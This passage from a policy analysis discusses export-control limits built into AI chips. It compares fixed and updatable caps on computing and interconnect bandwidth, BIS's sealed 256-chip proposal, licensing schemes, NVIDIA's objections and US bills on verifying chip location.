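| Export-grade encryption | 40 and 512 bits | Software | By 2000 | More than a quarter of secure servers still accepted 512-bit keys in 2015 |
| GEA-1 | 40 bits, undisclosed | Cipher design | About 1999 | Phones from 2016 to 2018 still supported it |
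| Gaming cards | About half of normal mining speed | Driver, firmware and chip | September 2022 | NVIDIA lifted the limit about a month later |
| CMP 170HX | Slow arithmetic | Not fully disclosed | September 2022 | No change |
| Fast computers | None in the machine | Export rule only | Limit raised five times by 2002 | Nothing to change |

Limits that could be changed were not always removed promptly. Export-grade encryption and the mining limiter were both software, but the encryption outlasted its purpose by at least 15 years and the limiter by about a month. One company controlled the limiter, knew exactly when its purpose had ended and was already sending drivers to its customers. Removing weak encryption depended on a huge number of server operators, many of whom probably didn't know they still supported it. An AI chip's firmware is closer to the mining limiter, because normally only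 the maker can issue a valid update. But customers must also be willing to install the update, and they will be more willing when it removes a limit than when it adds one.

Publicity and testing also mattered. Content distribution networks left weak keys in place for years, then removed them within days of the FREAK announcement. The rule against GEA-1 existed for eight years before the industry began testing for it. Outside researchers found both problems, and the bodies that had created the limits had not tracked where they were still in use.

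The effect of a fixed limit can change over time even though the number doesn't. The 512-bit limit on encryption keys became dangerous because breaking a key of that length became easier every year. The 18,000-metre altitude cut-off on GPS receivers hasn't become more or less strict, because missiles still fly above that height. A cap on a chip's computing rate is more like the key-length limit, because software keeps improving and makes a given rate more useful.

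These cases overrepresent fixed limits that caused trouble, because people wrote about them when something went wrong or at least annoyed someone. A limit that never affected the product's owner, or that disappeared when the owner threw the product away, would have left almost no record. Most GPS receivers in cars and phones will never go near 18,000 metres, and their owners have no reason to know that a cut-off exists. There is also no count of how many copies of 40-bit software people routinely replaced before the weakness mattered.

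The encryption scans are a partial exception because they covered all the servers they could reach, including those without the problem. In March 2015, 91.6% of secure sites among the million most popular did not accept the export-grade keys that Logjam used, so the old limit did not endanger them. Some had removed support for those keys and others had never had it. Researchers could measure this because web servers respond to connections from anyone on the internet, but nobody can scan the world's GPS receivers or CMP cards this way.

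Successes are missing from the record too. If the GPS cut-offs ever stopped someone from building a working missile, that person is unlikely to have published an account of it. The available evidence is therefore better for learning how fixed limits fail than for estimating how often they fail.

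## Proposals to put limits in hardware, and whether the number should be changeable

In October 2023, BIS issued a document under which the A800's slow links no longer kept it outside the chip controls. The same document asked for comments on a different kind of bandwidth limit. The A800's cap slowed the links between chips inside a server. BIS suggested leaving those links fast and slowing the connections between groups of chips instead. A buyer could then train small or medium-sized models but would struggle to combine enough chips for a very large one. BIS would exempt products with this limit from the chip controls.

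According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody had built a chip with such a limit by April 2026. The evidence on these proposals therefore comes from design studies and the judgement of people who work on hardware controls. Those people disagree about whether anyone should be able to change the limit after the chip is sold.

### A sealed set of 256 chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example of how the limit might work. A manufacturer would build a product from up to 256 AI accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards. Chips inside the product would exchange data at full speed, but traffic between the product and anything outside it could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction.

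To keep other chips out, each device would identify itself with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but other devices can check. A "root of trust", a small tamperproof circuit on the device, would store the key. The maker would fix the outside rate, the size of the set and which devices belong to it.

Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own network card, which carried 50 GB/s each way, or 12,800 GB/s for 256 chips. BIS's example limit of 1 GB/s would have cut that outside connection by a factor of 12,800. That is still enough for many purposes, such as loading training data. At four bytes per token, the whole text that DeepSeek used to train V3 would load in about 16 hours. Training one model across several sets of chips would be much harder, because each set has to send its corrections and receive those of the others. Limiting the connection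 in one direction would therefore be enough to slow this kind of training. For a model of V3's size, one full exchange would take 22 minutes, while a training step took 20 seconds.

BIS offered both numbers only as examples and did not explain them. Neither would have aged well. V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, which would keep 256 H800s busy for 434 days:

```
today's methods:              2,664,000 ÷ 256 ÷ 24  =  434 days
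after three halvings:         434 ÷ 8               =  54 days
```

DeepSeek needed those same 54 days with 2,048 chips. At the 8.4-month halving time, a sealed set would catch up with that cluster in about 25 months. The limit also applies to the number of chips regardless of their speed, so a set of newer accelerators could do more work and still comply. A month after BIS's request, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training with infrequent communication. If it works for a model of V3's size, it would need an average outside rate of only about 0.7 GB/s, which is below BIS's figure.

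BIS asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. Responses were due by 18 December 2023. The request seems to have led to research but no regulation so far, and none of BIS's main threshold changes since then has included the exemption. In 2025, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still recommended fixed sets and bandwidth limits, and suggested giving companies time to comply because some of the mechanisms might need years of research.

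### Fixed set or adjustable cap

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed BIS's example into a design they called the "fixed set". The maker authorises each chip to connect only with the others in its group. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, reports on a workshop for specialists in chip security, machine learning and policy, and compares the fixed set with an alternative.

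The alternative is an "adjustable cap" on how many other chips each chip can connect with, which a trusted body, such as a regulator, can raise or lower. Each chip has a secure identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips also check the current cap periodically and drop connections if it has fallen. A regulator could give a university and a cloud company different caps on identical hardware.

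Chips in a fixed set will break. At the replacement rates recorded on the Delta supercomputer, a set of 256 would lose one or two chips a year, or about 6 to 13 over six years. The set would slowly shrink unless somebody could add replacements, which would require an update mechanism after all, with keys to protect. That mechanism could be limited to swapping members without raising the total. The workshop report leaves open how to do this securely.

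It is also unclear which equipment should enforce the limit. A chip or network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it, which isn't enough to measure a whole cluster. Cluster management software can detect more of the cluster, but it may be too easy for an owner to tamper with. One possible solution is to encrypt all data leaving a chip and limit how many other chips get the decryption keys. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer, but it would probably need more for its links to other chips.

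Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Networking limits built into the chip get the lowest rating, "speculative", meaning a concept with no clear path to implementation. Limits on external network equipment are rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing. This is a bigger problem for a fixed limit than for an adjustable one, which a regulator could set with a guess and correct later.

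### The case for a changeable number

The best-known argument for updates appears in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank. It raises the possibility of delivering new export rules to chips "through a simple software update". A security module on each chip would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was genuine and up to date. Some chips would also need a current operating licence, a digital key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically.

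Making chips stop working unless they are updated would solve a problem that kept export-grade encryption on web servers for 15 years: nobody had to update the servers. Chip owners have little reason to install an update that slows their chips down, but they would install it if the chips stopped working without it.

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could make such a system secure enough in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that it might take another four years for enough chips to have it. At the past pace of rule changes, BIS would alter its thresholds about seven to ten times in those five and a half to eight years. This is a reason not to choose the number at the start of development, and a maker that uses fuses can wait, because it can blow them when it tests the finished chips. Updates are needed mostly because of what happens after the sale.

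Kulp and colleagues at RAND also proposed "offline licensing", in which each licence would allow a certain amount of computation. Once the chip had used it up, it would run at 1% of its normal performance until the owner got another licence. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor. The circuits for offline licensing could be small. In one design by the researcher James Petrie, 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks the blocks would need to be larger to include protection against physical attack.

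A licence could also measure more than one quantity. The workshop report lists arithmetic, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy as candidates, and notes that tracking several would help regulators if the important inputs to AI development changed. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Apart from die area, these correspond to the main quantities that BIS has used to judge individual chips since 2022. But NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and they would need much stronger protection before a regulator could rely on them when a chip's owner is uncooperative.

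The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, also replied to BIS. In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) wanted explicit authority to change "(and likely lower)" thresholds over time for AI models that customers train on rented computers, not for chips. They argued that better algorithms and data can make a model more dangerous even if its size and training computation stay the same. For chips, this reasoning supports lower limits if the aim is denial, but much less if the aim is distance. BIS moved in the opposite direction in January 2026.

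The most elaborate proposal for changeable rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to check what the chip does and enforce rules on it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that governments should monitor the system's thresholds and renegotiate them. Governments could lower the permitted size of clusters without the devices if those clusters proved more dangerous than expected, or raise it if safeguards worked well.

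The participating governments could change a numerical limit inside the devices by signing new firmware. But the threshold that determines which chips must have a device is only an agreement, and a country that makes its own chips could stop observing it. An update mechanism therefore can't replace negotiation.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of the same series, set a goal of deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still listed the technology among those without working prototypes, which leaves its developers little time to meet that goal.

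Even with an update mechanism, someone has to choose and issue a new number. Ansari cites research that found that revisions to legal thresholds for AI training lag behind improvements in algorithms and are delayed by procedure. American chip thresholds have changed often enough that delay may be less of a worry than error. A mistaken threshold published by BIS today would affect exports until BIS corrected it, but the same mistake sent out as a compulsory update could slow chips that hospitals and laboratories had bought legally years before.

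### The case for a number nobody can change

Most of these authors prefer flexibility, but the risks they describe make a fairly strong case for a fixed limit. If a limit can be changed, somebody must hold a key that marks changes as genuine. A thief or a dishonest official with that key could raise the limit on a great many chips, or lower it for a competitor. A fuse that directly controls the hardware has no such key. The workshop report lists as an open question whether a regulator can adjust limits remotely without making them easy for a moderately well-equipped opponent to bypass.

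A fixed limit also gives the seller no new power over the buyer's machine. The buyer knows at purchase how slow the chip is and can pay accordingly. With an updatable limit, the buyer also has to consider what a foreign government might do to the chip in a crisis. Ansari doubts that remote disabling is politically feasible because it would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as their model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off.

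The Clipper chip was an earlier attempt to build government access into hardware. The NSA designed it in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting American agencies listen in once they established their authority to do so. Critics objected to its threat to privacy and its technical weaknesses, and few companies or customers adopted it.

Fixed limits should also be simpler to inspect. Inspectors could measure a sample of chips when they arrive and later check that nobody has physically altered them. A measurement of an updatable chip is valid only for the firmware installed that day, so inspectors would need continuing proof of which version each chip was running. To confirm that a limit is fixed, inspectors would also need the design documents, because a speed test cannot show whether new firmware could lift it.

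Finally, governments that distrust each other might find a fixed limit more credible. Suppose two rivals agree to buy only sealed sets of 256 chips. If the number is permanent, each has to trust only the hardware, and not also a keyholder whom the other might persuade to raise the number in secret.

To address this problem, Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that experts from several countries review, or a new design that the rivals develop together. If cooperation proved too difficult, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave the same output. In their example, this would increase the cost of the protection from about 5% to 10%. These measures could make an updatable limit more acceptable, but a fixed limit would need some of them too, since a promise that the visible control is permanent will not reassure a buyer who suspects a hidden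 one. Chinese officials already had such suspicions about the H20.

A permanent design can also make a security flaw permanent. If researchers find a weakness in a cryptographic method built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the hardware. BIS's sealed set would depend on such methods for its signatures, whereas a fuse that turns off a link would not. The workshop report assumes that companies replace AI chips about every three years, which would limit the damage from any flaw. Records of actual chips suggest that at least six years is more likely, which would give attackers at least twice as long to look for one. A designer could reduce this problem by keeping the number in fuses and allowing updates only to the surrounding security software.

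### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA summed up its own position in August 2025 as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also argued that controls built into chips would create permanent weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. The company had just faced the Chinese regulator's questions, and it had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the objections deserve an answer on their merits. They apply to fixed and updatable limits in different degrees:

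| Objection | Fixed limit | Updatable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | No, if the chip has no other remote control | Yes, since somebody can change the chip after the sale |
| Kill switches | Not for a simple speed cap, but RAND's fixed set would stop working if it detected tampering | Yes, if the chip stops or slows down when a licence runs out |
| Spyware | No, because the chip has nothing to report | Partly, if the chip must report its firmware version or use |
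| Permanent weaknesses | Yes, if the mechanism has a flaw, which an update may not repair | Yes, though the maker can repair some flaws |
| Loss of trust | Yes, if buyers cannot verify the design | Yes, and buyers must also trust the keyholder |

Buyers know about a documented update mechanism, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but that may make little difference to a customer in a rival country. NVIDIA can hardly object to fixed limits in principle, since it designed and sold the A800, H800 and H20 with reduced performance. Its objections to remote control are much stronger.

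The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes both RAND's fixed set and its offline licensing. The term "kill switch" fits offline licensing well, since that design would cut a chip's performance by 99%. It fits the fixed set less well, because the owner would keep a working group of chips indefinitely as long as nobody tampered with it.

### Designs between the two

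Several designs fall between a number that nobody can change and one that a single keyholder can change at will. They restrict which way the number can change, when it can change, or who must authorise the change, or they put the limit in a part that is easier to replace. The table shows how well each would work if BIS tightened its rule, relaxed it, or began to measure something else.

| Design | Rule tightens | Rule relaxes | Rule measures something else |
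|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Becomes too loose | Becomes too strict | Restricts only the old quantity |
| Limit that can only tighten | Can follow | Becomes too strict | Can follow if the maker included a control for the new quantity, but can't release the old one |
| Limit that ends on a set date | Becomes too loose | Too strict until that date | Releases the old quantity on that date, but doesn't restrict the new one |
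| Licence that needs renewal | Follows at the next renewal | Follows at the next renewal | Follows if the chip can measure and restrict the new quantity |
| Change that needs several signatures | Follows if the signatories agree | Follows if the signatories agree | Needs agreement and a suitable control |
| Limit in the server or rack | Follows once someone resets or replaces the part | Follows once someone resets or replaces the part | Works for traffic and the number of chips, but not for memory bandwidth inside a chip |

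**Tightening only.** A maker could include spare fuses that lower the limit when blown. A thief could not then use a stolen key to make a chip faster, but could slow one permanently, and a mistaken command would do the same. The limit also could not be raised if the rules were later relaxed. Suppose BIS had used such a mechanism in October 2023 to cut an A800's TPP from 4,992 to just under 2,400, below both tiers of the new rule. The owner would have lost 52% of the chip's computing rate. The chip would still have been held to that lower rate in January 2026, when BIS became willing to consider chips almost nine times as fast.

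**Expiry.** Two opposite designs go by this name. In one, the limit ends on a date set by the maker, and the chip then runs at full speed. This protects the owner from a limit that everyone has forgotten, but the maker has to guess the right date in advance. With a three-year term, an A800 sold in January 2023 would have regained its full link speed in January 2026, more than two years after BIS dropped the link threshold. If the rules had become stricter instead, the chip would still have sped up. The chip would also need a clock that the owner could not reset.

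In the other design, permission to run at full speed expires unless someone renews it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the rules might last three months, after which the owner must install a new one. An update would reach every compliant chip within about three months, even if its owner objected. But chips could stop if a war, a bankruptcy or a political quarrel disrupted the body that issues renewals. To limit the harm, an expired device could return to a basic set of rules, which would be restrictive but still allow small computations, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights.

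**Several signatures.** In the same proposal, every member of a small group of major states or blocs has to sign a change. No single government could then rewrite the rules for its own benefit, but the least worried government could block any tightening. By the same logic, the most worried one could block any relaxation. As an illustration, if five governments each accepted 80% of proposed changes and decided independently, only about a third of the changes would pass:

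```
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8  =  0.33
```

The more signatures a change needs, the harder the limit is to change. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules, so that a deadlock wouldn't shut down everyone's chips. This could work for an international agreement among members with similar power. An American export limit needs something simpler, such as one signature from BIS and another from the chipmaker, so that a thief would have to steal two signing keys. This would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer, who would see both signatories as on the same side.

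A limit on traffic could be built into the server or rack, either in the network equipment or in a sealed enclosure around a group of chips. If the rule changed, a technician could replace a relatively cheap part and keep the expensive processors. This placement also suits BIS's original aim, since a large group's outside connection belongs more to the rack than to any one chip. But data centres use equipment from many suppliers in many arrangements, and a restricted switch might slow work unrelated to AI.

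Sealed enclosures also have to let out a lot of heat and allow for repairs. If each of 10,000 protected chips gave one false alarm every hundred years, the operator would still get about two a week, and some designs would respond to each by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

American rules have often changed what they measure, and none of these designs deals fully with that. The most promising is a renewable licence on a chip that can meter and restrict several quantities, but even that would not fully cover the November 2026 rule, which depends on where a customer has its headquarters and on the total TPP of all the chips involved. A chip can measure its own arithmetic, but it cannot detect who owns the company that rents it. A sealed set of 256 H200s would have a total TPP of about 4.05 million, so a data centre could supply two such sets to a Chinese company without reaching the new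 threshold of 12 million, but a third would exceed it.

The government could also promise not to apply rule changes to certain chips. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt exported hardware that had them from new restrictions. This would encourage chipmakers to invest, because a new threshold could not strand their stock, as happened with the H20. But the government would have less room to respond if the approved chips turned out to be more capable than expected.

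### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding chips rather than slowing them down. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be able to verify their location, to help detect smuggling. The method its supporters favour measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a computer in a known place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this method is accurate to about 50 miles. Chipmakers could add the check through a software update.

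The bill sets no numeric limit on computing rate, memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The Action Fund quotes a provision that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a prohibition, but the quoted text only means that the bill does not require such mechanisms. It would not stop a chipmaker from adding a limit voluntarily, or BIS from using another law to ask for one.

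Some of the bill's allies would go further. In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the Democratic congressman Bill Foster called for time-limited licences as well as circuits that prove a chip's location. Such a licence could disable a smuggled chip without having to set a maximum speed for legal ones.

The executive branch has shown a similar preference. The Trump administration's AI plan directs officials to explore location verification, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that they were doing so, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, described earlier, cover which chips companies may export and who can block a sale, but neither would require chipmakers to build a numeric limit into a chip.
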